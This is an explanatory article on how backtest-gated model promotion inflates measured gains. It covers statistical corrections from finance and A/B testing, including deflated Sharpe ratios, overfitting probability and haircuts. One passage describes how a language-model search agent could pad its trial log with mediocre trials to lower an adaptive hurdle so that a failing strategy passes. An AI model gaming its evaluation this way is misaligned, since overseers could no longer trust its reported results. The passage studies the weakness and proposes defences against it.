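# Selection bias when AI model updates are gated by backtests against the incumbent

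## How an update gate works and where its bias comes from

An update gate is a rule for deciding when a new version of a model replaces the old one. Operators first run a *backtest*, which scores the version in use (the *incumbent*, or "champion" in much of the industry literature) and the proposed version (the *challenger*) on stored past cases. If the challenger scores higher, they deploy it in place of the incumbent, and this replacement is called a *promotion*. Lenders use update gates for credit models, trading firms for strategies, and software companies for chatbots and agents.

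The rule has a statistical flaw even when applied carefully. A score from a few hundred cases is an estimate that depends on both a version's quality and luck, and the gate selects versions with high scores. On average, high scores include more good luck than low ones, so the versions that pass tend to be worse than their scores indicate, and some are worse than the versions they replaced.

### The parts of a gate

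A round begins with an incumbent and one or more challengers. A challenger may be the same model retrained on newer data, a different learning algorithm, or a language model with a rewritten instruction. All of them run on the *selection set*, the stored cases whose scores decide promotions. Because all versions answer the same cases, the comparison is paired. The *measured gain* is the challenger's score minus the incumbent's, averaged over these cases. The *true gain* is the same difference averaged over the whole population of cases. If the highest measured gain exceeds a threshold, often zero, the challenger with that gain becomes the incumbent for the next round. A promotion is false when the true gain is zero or negative.

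The practice comes from consumer credit, where the credit-scoring company FICO launched its TRIAD account-management system in the mid-1980s. It began as a live experiment. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* describes a challenger that handles a small share of customers, usually under a tenth, while the incumbent handles the rest, until the test has run long enough to reach significant results. FICO's *Adaptive Control* holds that only real transactions in a live environment can show which approach is better. Lenders replayed historical data only to help decide whether a new strategy deserved a live test. A gate that runs on backtests alone skips the live test and bases the final decision on the replay.

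Current software makes that easy. DataRobot's *Challengers* documents a machine-learning platform that stores the requests the incumbent has answered, replays them through up to four challengers, shows the accuracies side by side, and has a button for promoting a challenger. The documentation rightly warns users to compare models on data that none of them trained on, but this warning does not cover data that was used to choose the incumbent but not to train it. LangChain's *Run backtests on a new version of an agent* describes a similar process for agents built on language models, in which users collect production runs, turn their inputs into a dataset, run the new version on it and compare the results. Its worked example demonstrates the software with eleven inputs, which are far too few to rank two agents.

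*PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) gives pseudocode for a complete credit-scoring gate. Every month, the program scores the incumbent on the most recent validation window, trains challengers from several algorithms (each retrained in two ways), scores them on the same window, and keeps the model with the highest score. The pseudocode sets no minimum margin, so a challenger can replace the incumbent with any lead, though the process the paper describes also includes human oversight.

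### The noise in a paired comparison

Suppose a grader marks every answer right or wrong. The difference between the two versions' scores then comes only from the *discordant items*, which one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the challenger alone is right on a share a of items and the incumbent alone on a share b, the gain is a − b and the discordant share is d = a + b. The variance of the difference on one item is d − (a − b)². When the two versions are close in accuracy, the squared term is negligible, so the standard error of the gain measured on n independent items is about √(d/n).

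With 400 items and d = 10%, the standard error is √(0.10/400) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. Forty items are discordant, and a challenger that wins 23 and loses 17 shows a gain of 1.5 points. Forty tosses of a fair coin give 23 or more heads about one time in five. The 10% is realistic, since *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured per-item variances between about 0.03 and 0.2 when language models rewrote their own instructions.

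Pairing helps considerably. If two versions with 80% accuracy were each scored on their own 400 items, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.8 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 model comparisons from a public leaderboard, the paired test (McNemar's test, which uses only discordant items) needs a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the usual unpaired formula gives. Even with pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a gain δ at the conventional 5% level requires about 7.85·d/δ² items, where d is the share of discordant items. With d = 10%, detecting a gain of one point requires about 7,800 items, and a set of 400 is adequate only for gains of about 4.4 points or more.

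Public benchmarks often miss this standard too. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, were too small to resolve. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the count to six. Grouping matters because √(d/n) treats the items as independent, and stored cases from the same few customers or the same week carry less information than the same number of independent cases.

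### Why the best score is too high

Economists know this problem from auctions as the *winner's curse*. When several firms bid on a tract whose value nobody knows exactly, the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extended the idea to decision analysis, where an analyst ranks alternatives by estimated value and picks the top one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published an overlapping analysis a year later, credits Smith and Winkler with the term "optimizer's curse" in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

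In a gate, the measured gain of challenger k is its true gain plus two errors, c and η_k. The error c is common to all challengers in a round because they face the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those items, every challenger looks good. The error η_k belongs to challenger k alone. If every true gain is zero, a challenger picked in advance has an expected measured gain of zero on fresh items, because both errors average zero there. But the gate uses the largest measured gain, which is then c plus the largest η_k. With normally distributed errors, the expected value of the largest η_k is σ_η·κ, where σ_η is the standard deviation of the challengers' own errors and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

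With ten challengers, κ is 1.54. In the 400-item example, if the challengers share none of the error, the best of ten that offer no real improvement looks about 1.54 × 1.58 ≈ 2.4 points better than the incumbent. If half the variance is shared, σ_η falls to 1.12 points and the apparent gain to about 1.7. Half the variance is shared when each version's score has an independent error of equal size. Hu and Tang's data come close to this, with the candidates' own errors making up 44 to 60% of the variance.

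| Challengers, none better than the incumbent | κ | Apparent gain of the best, independent errors | Apparent gain of the best, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

In the half-shared case, the incumbent and the ten challengers all have the same chance of getting the highest score by luck. A gate with threshold zero keeps the incumbent only when the incumbent scores highest, so ten rounds in eleven end in a false promotion.

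The winner's estimate is less inflated when the alternatives differ in true quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, give the average inflation for three alternatives whose estimates err with a standard deviation of one. When the three are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best one 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the bias shrinks more slowly than it reported. Using more test items also reduces the bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that when K equally good models are scored on one shared set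 of n items with normal errors, the bias in the winner's average score shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many items halve it.

Selection can still find real improvements despite this bias. If the true gains of the ten challengers vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, and each challenger's own error still has a standard deviation of 1.12 points, Hu and Tang's formula gives the winner an average measured gain of 2.3 points, of which 1.0 is real.

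*Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the error in the winning estimate in two ways, relative to the true value of the *selected* option and relative to the true value of the *best* option. The first error is the relevant one for predicting how the promoted version will perform. On average, it is at least as large as the second, since the selected option cannot be better than the best one. The paper also warns that correcting the bias can add so much variance that a team can no longer tell whether deployment is worthwhile.

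More items do not remove every error, either. If the scoring method favours some challengers, for example because a grader gives long answers higher scores than they deserve, then the winner is partly the one that the method overrates most. *Decision System Engineering* makes this point about selection in general. A larger selection set only measures the inflated scores more precisely.

### Three sources of false promotion

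The bias above comes from choosing among several challengers in a single round. A significance threshold does not remove this bias unless the threshold accounts for the number of challengers. In the 400-item example, a single challenger must beat the incumbent by 2.6 points to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The best of ten challengers with no real advantage passes in 40% of rounds if the errors are independent, and in about 25% if half the variance is shared. In quantitative finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of attempts.

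*Repeated testing* produces false promotions even with one challenger per round and new items every time. A challenger that is only as good as the incumbent passes a zero threshold a little under half the time, because the incumbent stays in place when they tie. Such a challenger rarely passes a test at the 5% significance level, but a team that runs that test monthly on challengers like this still has a 46% chance of at least one false promotion in a year. Checking a running comparison repeatedly and stopping when it looks favourable also makes a false promotion more likely, even within a single test. Kotawala applied a test that stays valid under such continuous checking and found that it roughly doubled the threshold.

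The credit gate of Amed and colleagues faces both of these problems but still produced good results. In the twelfth month on a set of peer-to-peer loans, the promoted model had an AUC of 0.701, while the original model, never updated, had fallen to 0.679. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The validation sample held 99,120 loans, so noise was small, and borrowers' behaviour had shifted enough for updates to bring real gains. The comparison measures the combined effect of the gate and the monthly retraining, so it cannot show how many individual promotions were sound.

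*Adaptive reuse* begins when the gate uses the same items for many decisions and later challengers depend on earlier results. Suppose each challenger differs from the incumbent only in arbitrary changes to its answers on a few stored items. The gate keeps a change if it happens to raise the score and drops it otherwise. After enough rounds the score approaches 100%, while performance on new cases stays the same. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers who build on whatever scored well carry its accidental fit to those items into the next version. An automated proposer that reads the incumbent's failures does so faster. Counting the tests is no longer enough, because the challengers were not fixed in advance. Hu and Tang point out that the error rate of a standard test holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items, and that either picking the best of several candidates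 or reusing the items invalidates it.

### Lucky challengers and lucky incumbents

A lucky score can get a challenger through the gate even if it is worse than the incumbent. Among the versions that pass, the gate's record overstates the gains of the worst ones the most. Suppose a challenger is truly one standard error worse than the incumbent, which is 1.6 points in the example. It passes a zero threshold 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain overstates its true gain by 1.53 standard errors on average, by a calculation in Hu and Tang. The log then shows an average improvement of 0.8 points, when the true change was a loss of 1.6 points.

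Once promoted, the same version becomes an incumbent whose score is inflated by luck. If the gate reuses the same items, that inflation lowers the measured gain of every later challenger. Suppose the best of ten equal challengers was promoted because luck added 1.7 points to its score. The next challenger, scored on the same 400 items, must truly be about 1.7 points better to have an even chance of outscoring it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in and describe it as an implicit threshold. It keeps out good challengers as well as bad ones. The effect is weaker when the new challenger is a light revision of the incumbent, because the revision inherits much of the same luck. Its strength in running systems is hard to isolate.

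The obvious remedy is to re-score the incumbent at each comparison, but research on evolutionary algorithms shows that this can make a search less robust to noise. These algorithms mutate a stored solution and keep the result if it scores at least as well. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) argues for re-scoring because, if an old lucky score is kept, the search may stall for a long time while all offspring look worse than the parent. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved nearly the opposite for a standard test problem on strings of n bits. With re-scoring, the simplest such algorithm stays efficient only if noise occurs at a rate of order (log n)/n² or less. Without re-scoring, it tolerates a constant rate. Each re-scoring may give the incumbent an unluckily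 low score, which lets a worse challenger replace it. A stored lucky score does harm only until the search finds a solution whose true score is as high.

The argument depends on that last step, which requires challengers to differ from one another by more than the noise. Antipov and Doerr state the same condition for their setting. If challengers are near-copies of the incumbent and the selection set is small, there may never be one good enough to match the lucky score. When a gate uses stored data, re-scoring also requires drawing new items, because a deterministic model run on the old items gets the same score, including the same lucky error.

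### Drift

Fresh items remove the blocking but still allow *drift*, a fall in quality across promotions that the gate's results do not show. Hu and Tang analyze a simple case in which every challenger is worse than its incumbent by the same small amount, the items are new each round, and the gate promotes any challenger with a positive measured gain. Each round, quality falls on average by that small amount times the probability of a promotion, even though every promoted challenger measures better than its incumbent. Drift is faster with more challengers per round and slower with more items.

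In the running example, each round tests ten challengers on 400 fresh items, half the error variance is shared, and each challenger is truly one point worse than the version it would replace. At least one challenger passes in about 71% of rounds. Over twelve rounds, this leads to eight or nine promotions with an average reported gain of 1.3 points. The reported gains add up to about 11 points, but the system has actually become about 8.5 points worse. With 6,400 items, at least one of the same challengers would pass in only 4% of rounds.

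Unlike the luck of any single version, drift accumulates in the models' true quality, and the gate does not routinely compare the twelfth version with the first. Reusing test items limits drift because, on a fixed set of 400 items scored right or wrong, each promotion must raise the incumbent's number of correct answers by at least one. The promotions must therefore end eventually, though the last model may be poor despite a high score. Drift can also occur without noise, because a gate that deliberately tolerates a small loss at each step, as rules with a non-inferiority margin do, can let those losses add up even when it measures each one correctly.

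## Trading strategies chosen by backtest

Trading strategies are hard to choose by backtest because market returns are so noisy that several years of data may not separate a good strategy from a worthless one. A computer can also test millions of candidates on those same years. Researchers in finance have therefore spent more than a decade on corrections for the winner's curse. Most of these corrections also apply to gates for AI models, though some need changes.

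### Good Sharpe ratios from worthless strategies

The standard score for a strategy is the *Sharpe ratio*, its average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) multiply the annual ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-statistic, a common measure of statistical significance, for the hypothesis that the strategy earns nothing. A worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio, measured over y years, therefore has a standard error of about 1/√y, or 0.45 over five years. The three well-known stock strategies that Harvey and Liu examine have ratios between 0.43 and 0.78. Five years of returns at those ratios would not distinguish any of them from luck in a two-sided test at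 the 5% level.

With this much noise, a search through random data soon finds a strategy that looks good. Harvey (2015), in *Lucky Factors Presentation*, shows one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, a t-statistic of 2.91, consistent returns and acceptable losses, which is in fact one of 200 random series with a true mean of zero. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describe a public web tool that generates random prices and tries every combination of entry day, holding period, stop-loss level and direction of the bet. In their main example, the best combination has a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used to choose it and −0.18 on the rest.

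The *minimum backtest length* limits how many strategies can be tried on a given amount of data. With y years of data, the best of N worthless strategies has an average backtested Sharpe ratio of about κ/√y, where κ is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This average equals 1 when y = κ², which is about two years for seven strategies, five years for 45, and between ten and eleven years for a thousand. Bailey and colleagues therefore advise trying no more than 45 variations on five years of daily prices. These lengths are a bare minimum, because the best worthless strategy still has a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1 on average.

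### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of trials and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Their method starts with a hurdle, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent worthless trials would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. The expression in square brackets is an approximation to κ. The deflated Sharpe ratio, or DSR, then compares the selected strategy with the hurdle:

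DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + ((g₄ − 1)/4)·SR²)]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period (per day if the returns are daily), T is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness and g₄ their kurtosis. The same lead over the hurdle is stronger evidence when the record is longer. Negative skewness, typical of strategies that make many small gains and a few large losses, enlarges the denominator and lowers the result, as does high kurtosis, which means frequent extreme returns. For normal returns, with skewness 0 and kurtosis 3, the denominator is close to 1.

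*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a worked example in code, uses a strategy chosen from 100 trials, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5, and the strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. These inputs give a hurdle of 0.113 per day, or 1.79 per year. The strategy's daily ratio is 0.157, which exceeds the hurdle by 0.045. Multiplying this difference by √1249 and dividing by 1.24 gives 1.28 standard errors. The resulting DSR is 0.90, below the usual requirement of 0.95. With normal returns it would be 0.94. It would have reached 0.95 if the analyst had run only about 45 trials with the same variance in Sharpe ratios.

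The example's author mistakenly reads a DSR of 0.90 as a 90% chance that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio. The DSR is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio *equals the hurdle* would score below the observed value. The chance that this strategy makes money also depends on what share of the strategies people try are good, which the formula doesn't include. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios, along with ignoring the test's power and not adjusting for multiple testing.

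A DSR below 0.5 means that the strategy fell short of the hurdle. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 policies for trading the shares of PepsiCo against those of Coca-Cola. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423, so it did slightly worse than the best of 901 worthless policies would on average.

The formula also assumes that returns on different days are independent, but volatile days tend to follow volatile days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a variance for the Sharpe ratio that allows for this clustering. This changes the standard error, but the number of trials still needs a separate correction.

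### Counting the trials

N, the number of trials, is the hardest input to get right because trials are seldom independent. A rule that averages the last 50 days of prices makes nearly the same trades as one that averages 51, so testing both adds little to the chance of a lucky result. Analysts therefore estimate an *effective* number of trials. One method groups the return series by their correlations and counts the groups. Another uses the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, which show how many separate directions of variation the trials contain. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) applies an eigenvalue method to the parameter settings tried in a search, so that similar settings do not count as separate trials.

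In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose a hundred strategies per search and found that a hundred trials amounted to only six to eight independent return streams. With V unchanged, reducing N from 100 to 7 lowers the hurdle by 45%.

Whether N should be lowered for correlated trials depends on why they are correlated. If a hundred trials consist of seven groups of near-copies, seven is about the right count. But if all hundred share one component, such as exposure to the same market swings, and otherwise differ independently, that component shifts every Sharpe ratio by the same amount. V already excludes this shift, and the remaining differences are still a hundred separate draws. An analyst who also lowers N corrects twice for the same correlation and sets the hurdle too low.

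Missing trials also lower the hurdle. If the analyst in the worked example remembered only 10 of the 100 trials, and V stayed the same, the DSR would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026), which audits financial backtests, reports ordinary performance figures and intervals, conditional on the strategies in the study, rather than guessing the number of missing trials.

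A rough count is still much better than none, since the hurdle rises slowly with N. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded every trial in its project, 545 by the time it evaluated its pre-registered strategies and 1,620 after further exploration. Tripling the count raises the hurdle by only about a tenth. The length of the record mattered far more in that study. With 139 test days and 545 trials, the hurdle for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and all the strategies fell well short of it. The study computed V from the sampling error of a Sharpe ratio instead of the spread across trials, because most of the other trials had scores of different kinds.

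That choice also matters in the worked example. Sampling error alone over 1,250 days would give the annual ratios a variance of about 0.2, compared with the example's 0.5, so most of the spread must come from real differences between the trials or from chance variation in the spread itself. Using 0.2 would lower the annual hurdle from 1.79 to 1.14.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different approach checks whether the *selection procedure* works by repeating it on parts of the data. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method for this called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. It requires the full return series of every trial and has five steps.

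1. Put the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per trial, and cut the rows into an even number S of consecutive blocks of equal length.
2. List every way to choose half of the blocks. With S = 16 there are 12,870 ways. Each choice splits the data into an in-sample half and an out-of-sample half.
3. In each split, compute every trial's Sharpe ratio on the in-sample half and pick the winner.
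4. Rank all N trials on the out-of-sample half, with N as the top rank, and divide the winner's rank by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω.
5. Compute the logit λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner ranks below the median.

The *probability of backtest overfitting*, or PBO, is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less. It estimates how often the in-sample winner does no better than the median trial on the other half. Using blocks of consecutive days preserves most short-run patterns in returns. Each half is used once for selection and once for testing, so neither role gets systematically better data.

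Bailey and colleagues tested the method on 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule applied to 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a worthless rule less than a 1% chance of doing that well. The PBO was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%, so the method distinguished two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios.

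The cut-off is harder to justify. The paper suggests the customary 5%, but rejecting every strategy with a higher PBO would also reject the rule that exploited the planted pattern. The test can also make the opposite error and accept a strategy that has no real edge. If every trial is pure noise, the winner's rank in the other half is random and the PBO averages about 50% over many data sets, but it can be much lower on a single data set. For Harvey's 200 random series, it was 26%. A series that happened to do well throughout the period looks good in most halves, and no way of dividing the same history can show that it will stop doing well afterwards.

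The PBO can also be high when nothing is wrong, because if all the strategies are equally good, the winner in one half of the data is no more likely than the others to lead in the other half. The measure works only if the table includes every serious trial. Leaving out failures distorts the ranks, as does adding strategies that nobody expected to work. When each step of a search builds on the last, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the search's final result. They also warn against choosing strategies to minimise the PBO, because the selection could then overfit to the PBO itself.

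Bailey and colleagues consider a single test on a reserved final stretch of data unreliable in finance because the record is often too short to split, researchers already know how markets behaved in the reserved years, and a team that fails the test can revise its strategy and try again. Harvey and Liu add that changing the split to reduce one kind of error increases another. If researchers reserve half of 1,000 observations, they may miss good strategies during the search, and if they reserve only 100, they can hardly use the final test to distinguish good strategies from bad ones.

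### Haircuts for Sharpe ratios

Investors have long corrected for inflated backtests by halving the reported Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu instead convert the ratio into a p-value, adjust it for the number of tests, and convert the result back into a Sharpe ratio. The percentage reduction in the Sharpe ratio is the *haircut*. If N tests are independent and the single-test p-value is p, the adjusted p-value is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008. After 200 tests, the adjusted p-value is 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, a haircut of roughly 60%.

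| Strategy in Harvey and Liu | Annual Sharpe ratio | Haircut after 10 tests | After 50 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying stocks with high earnings relative to price | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Buying recent winners (momentum) | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against high-risk stocks | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

A flat 50% cut is thus too lenient for weak strategies and too harsh for strong ones. The Sharpe ratio's size only partly explains this. The third strategy's t-statistic implies about 87 years of data, against about 50 for the other two, and the longer record makes its ratio more certain.

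Harvey and Liu compare three ways to adjust for testing several strategies. Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's does the same to the smallest p-value, then lowers the multiplier for each larger one. Both limit the chance of any false discovery. The method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli instead limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. In an example with six strategies, five pass a single test at the 5% level, but only one passes Bonferroni's, two pass Holm's and four pass the third. Harvey and Liu favour the third for finance, where one bad strategy among several good ones is tolerable. With 300 tests, twenty years of monthly data and 10% volatility, the third method raises the average return a strategy needs to pass from 4.4% to 7.4% a year.

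A Sharpe ratio after its haircut is the ratio that would be equally significant if it had come from a single test, not a forecast of what the strategy will earn. To predict earnings, a firm needs an estimate of how much real skill varies among its candidates. In Hu and Tang's calculation, which uses such an estimate, 1.0 of the winner's 2.3 measured points was real.

### Backtests against later results

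*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 algorithms that users had built on Quantopian, an online platform for trading research. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Algorithms that users had backtested more often also showed larger gaps between backtest and later performance. This second finding is better evidence of overfitting, because noise in the later results could produce the first without any overfitting. The algorithms had at least six months of later results, and an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results.

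Academic predictors of stock returns have longer records. McLean and Pontiff studied 97 of them in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Compared with the original sample period, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, and attribute the further decline to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

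In 2023, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen responded to the wider pessimism with *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, which found that most published factors replicate and also work in a data set covering 93 countries. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret additional factors. A Bonferroni correction treats every extra test as another chance for a lucky result. Jensen and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model in which evidence about one factor informs the estimates for related factors, so many similar successes can strengthen the case for each. Their conclusion is compatible with McLean and Pontiff's, since a predictor can lose a quarter of its return and still be real. The conclusion does not extend to a firm's thousand unpublished variations of one rule, because published factors have usually had some economic justification and review, and many are supported by decades of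 data.

### Strategies proposed by language models

A language model agent may run dozens of backtests before it reports one number, so large searches are easy to run and easy to overlook. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every strategy a model tests and uses the count to deflate the results. Two frontier models searched for strategies among 453 US stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds, with up to a hundred candidates per search. None of the strategies they found passed the evaluation. Passive benchmarks did, so it was possible to pass, but the tests were demanding. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 31 years of data for an 80% chance of passing even a single two-sided test at the 5% level.

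The study also included a planted strategy with access to future prices, which had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed both the DSR and the PBO test. Both tests are designed to detect luck, and a strategy with access to the answers does well in every half of the data without it. Only restricting what the models could use kept such strategies out. Gençay also cites a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues re-tested published language-model strategies over two decades and more than a hundred securities and found that most of the reported advantage faded.

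In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay moved the hurdle inside the search and recalculated it after every trial from the number and spread of the scores so far. The system accepted a strategy only if it beat both the previous best and the hurdle. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 reported no certifiable discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On later data, the confidence interval for every group of searches included zero, so the hurdle changed what the searches reported without finding better strategies. Because no group showed a clear real edge, the experiment provides little evidence about how many good strategies such a gate would reject. Much of the searching was unnecessary, since a rule that stopped once the hurdle stayed above the best score reached the same outcome after eight or nine trials instead of a hundred.

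A searching agent could lower a moving hurdle by adding mediocre trials. Every additional trial raises κ, the factor for N, but a mediocre trial also reduces the measured spread V, which lowers the hurdle by more. Adding one trial with exactly the average score to a ledger of N trials lowers √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N) and raises κ by a fraction of only about 1/(2N·ln N). If an agent added a hundred average trials to an existing hundred, the hurdle would fall by about 23%, and a strategy that had failed might now pass. Gençay proposes two defences, a minimum value for V set in advance and a hurdle that can never fall. Under the second, an agent that already holds a good candidate still has a mild reason to add trials unlikely to raise the hurdle instead of exploring, because more unusual trials could raise it permanently.

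### The hurdle in an accuracy gate

The calculation also applies to a gate that compares models by accuracy. In the 400-item example, the measured gain has a standard error of 1.6 points. With 50 challengers that are only as good as the incumbent, κ is about 2.25, so the best of them looks about 3.6 points better than the incumbent on average. If the challengers share half of the error variance, this apparent gain is about 2.5 points.

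A gate should not use 3.6 points as its threshold, because an average winner reaches it. It also should not copy the requirement that the DSR be at least 0.95. The table compares five rules for 50 challengers with independent errors.

| Rule | Gain required | Chance that some challenger passes if all are worthless | Chance that a challenger truly 5 points better passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | above 0 points | almost 100% | over 99% |
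| Single test at the 5% level | 2.6 points | 92% | 94% |
| Expected best of 50 | 3.6 points | 44% | 81% |
| Test at the 5% level, corrected for 50 challengers | 4.9 points | 5% | 53% |
| Deflated score of at least 0.95 | 6.2 points | 0.2% | 22% |

The deflated score is so strict because it tests whether the true gain exceeds 3.6 points, while a gate only needs evidence that the gain exceeds zero. The corrected test checks directly for a gain above zero and misses fewer good challengers. The DSR is equally strict for a Sharpe ratio whenever V reflects only sampling error.

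Some parts of the method need little change. The expected maximum depends on approximately normal errors, which averages over hundreds of items usually have. The gate must still count every challenger, including those a developer tried and discarded. The corrections for skewness and kurtosis are unnecessary when answers are either right or wrong, because the discordant items already determine the standard error. The gate can therefore calculate the noise from the items instead of from the spread of past scores, which removes the weakness in Gençay's moving hurdle. Related test items cause the same problem as consecutive turbulent days.

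The cross-validation method works on a table with one row per test item and one column per challenger, as long as related items stay in the same block. For a gate, the winner should be compared with the incumbent, not the median challenger, so a more useful figure is the share of splits in which the challenger that wins on one half scores no better than the incumbent on the other half. With 400 items, each half has only 200, which raises the standard error to 2.2 points.

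The hurdle also assumes a fixed benchmark of zero excess return, but a challenger competes against an incumbent whose own score may include luck from an earlier selection. It further assumes that worthless trials have a true gain of exactly zero, so it is too high if most changes to a working model make it worse. More seriously, counting trials cannot correct for adaptive reuse, so the gate must also limit what it reveals.

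Unlike traders, who must wait a year for another year of returns, operators of AI models can often collect and label more cases. With 6,400 independent items instead of 400, the best of 50 worthless challengers would look only 0.9 points better than the incumbent, and a test corrected for all 50 would require a gain of 1.2 points instead of 4.9.

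## Product launches and decisions judged on the incumbent's data

Software companies often decide whether to launch a change by running a randomised online experiment, or A/B test, the counterpart of a lender's live test. Randomly chosen users get the change, and the rest keep the incumbent. Each version is measured on its own users, so nobody has to guess how the change would have performed. The winner's curse remains, because the company launches the changes with high measured gains and then reports those same gains.

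### Overstated launches

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, analysed the total gain that a company reports for all the changes it launches, a problem they met at Airbnb. Suppose a change has a true effect a, its measured effect has a normal error with standard deviation s, and the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds c. On average, each tested change then adds

s·φ((c − a)/s)

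to the overstatement of the total, where φ is the standard normal density. This average includes the changes that never launch, which add nothing. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, gives the matching figure for a change that does launch, which is the same expression divided by the probability of a launch.

For a worthless change, a is zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level sets c at 1.645s, and φ(1.645) is 0.103, so each worthless change tested adds an average of about 0.1 standard errors to the total reported gain. Only one in twenty of these changes launches, so each launch overstates its gain by an average of 0.103/0.05, or about 2.1 standard errors. A company that tests a hundred such changes launches about five and reports a total gain of about ten standard errors, although the true gain is zero.

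| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of launch | Overstatement per change tested | Overstatement per change launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.10 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| 1.645 (at the threshold) | 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2.49 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Changes with true effects near the threshold add the most to the total, because they launch far more often than worthless ones.

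Correcting the total requires the true effects, which nobody knows, so Lee and Shen's estimator uses the measured effects instead. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, note that this corrects the total for a group of launches and not the estimate for any single one. Even for a group, the correction is approximate. For a change with no true effect it averages 0.14 standard errors when it should be 0.10, and for a change whose true effect equals the launch threshold it averages 0.28 when it should be 0.40. These errors partly cancel if the company tests a mixture of changes.

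### Shrinking the estimates

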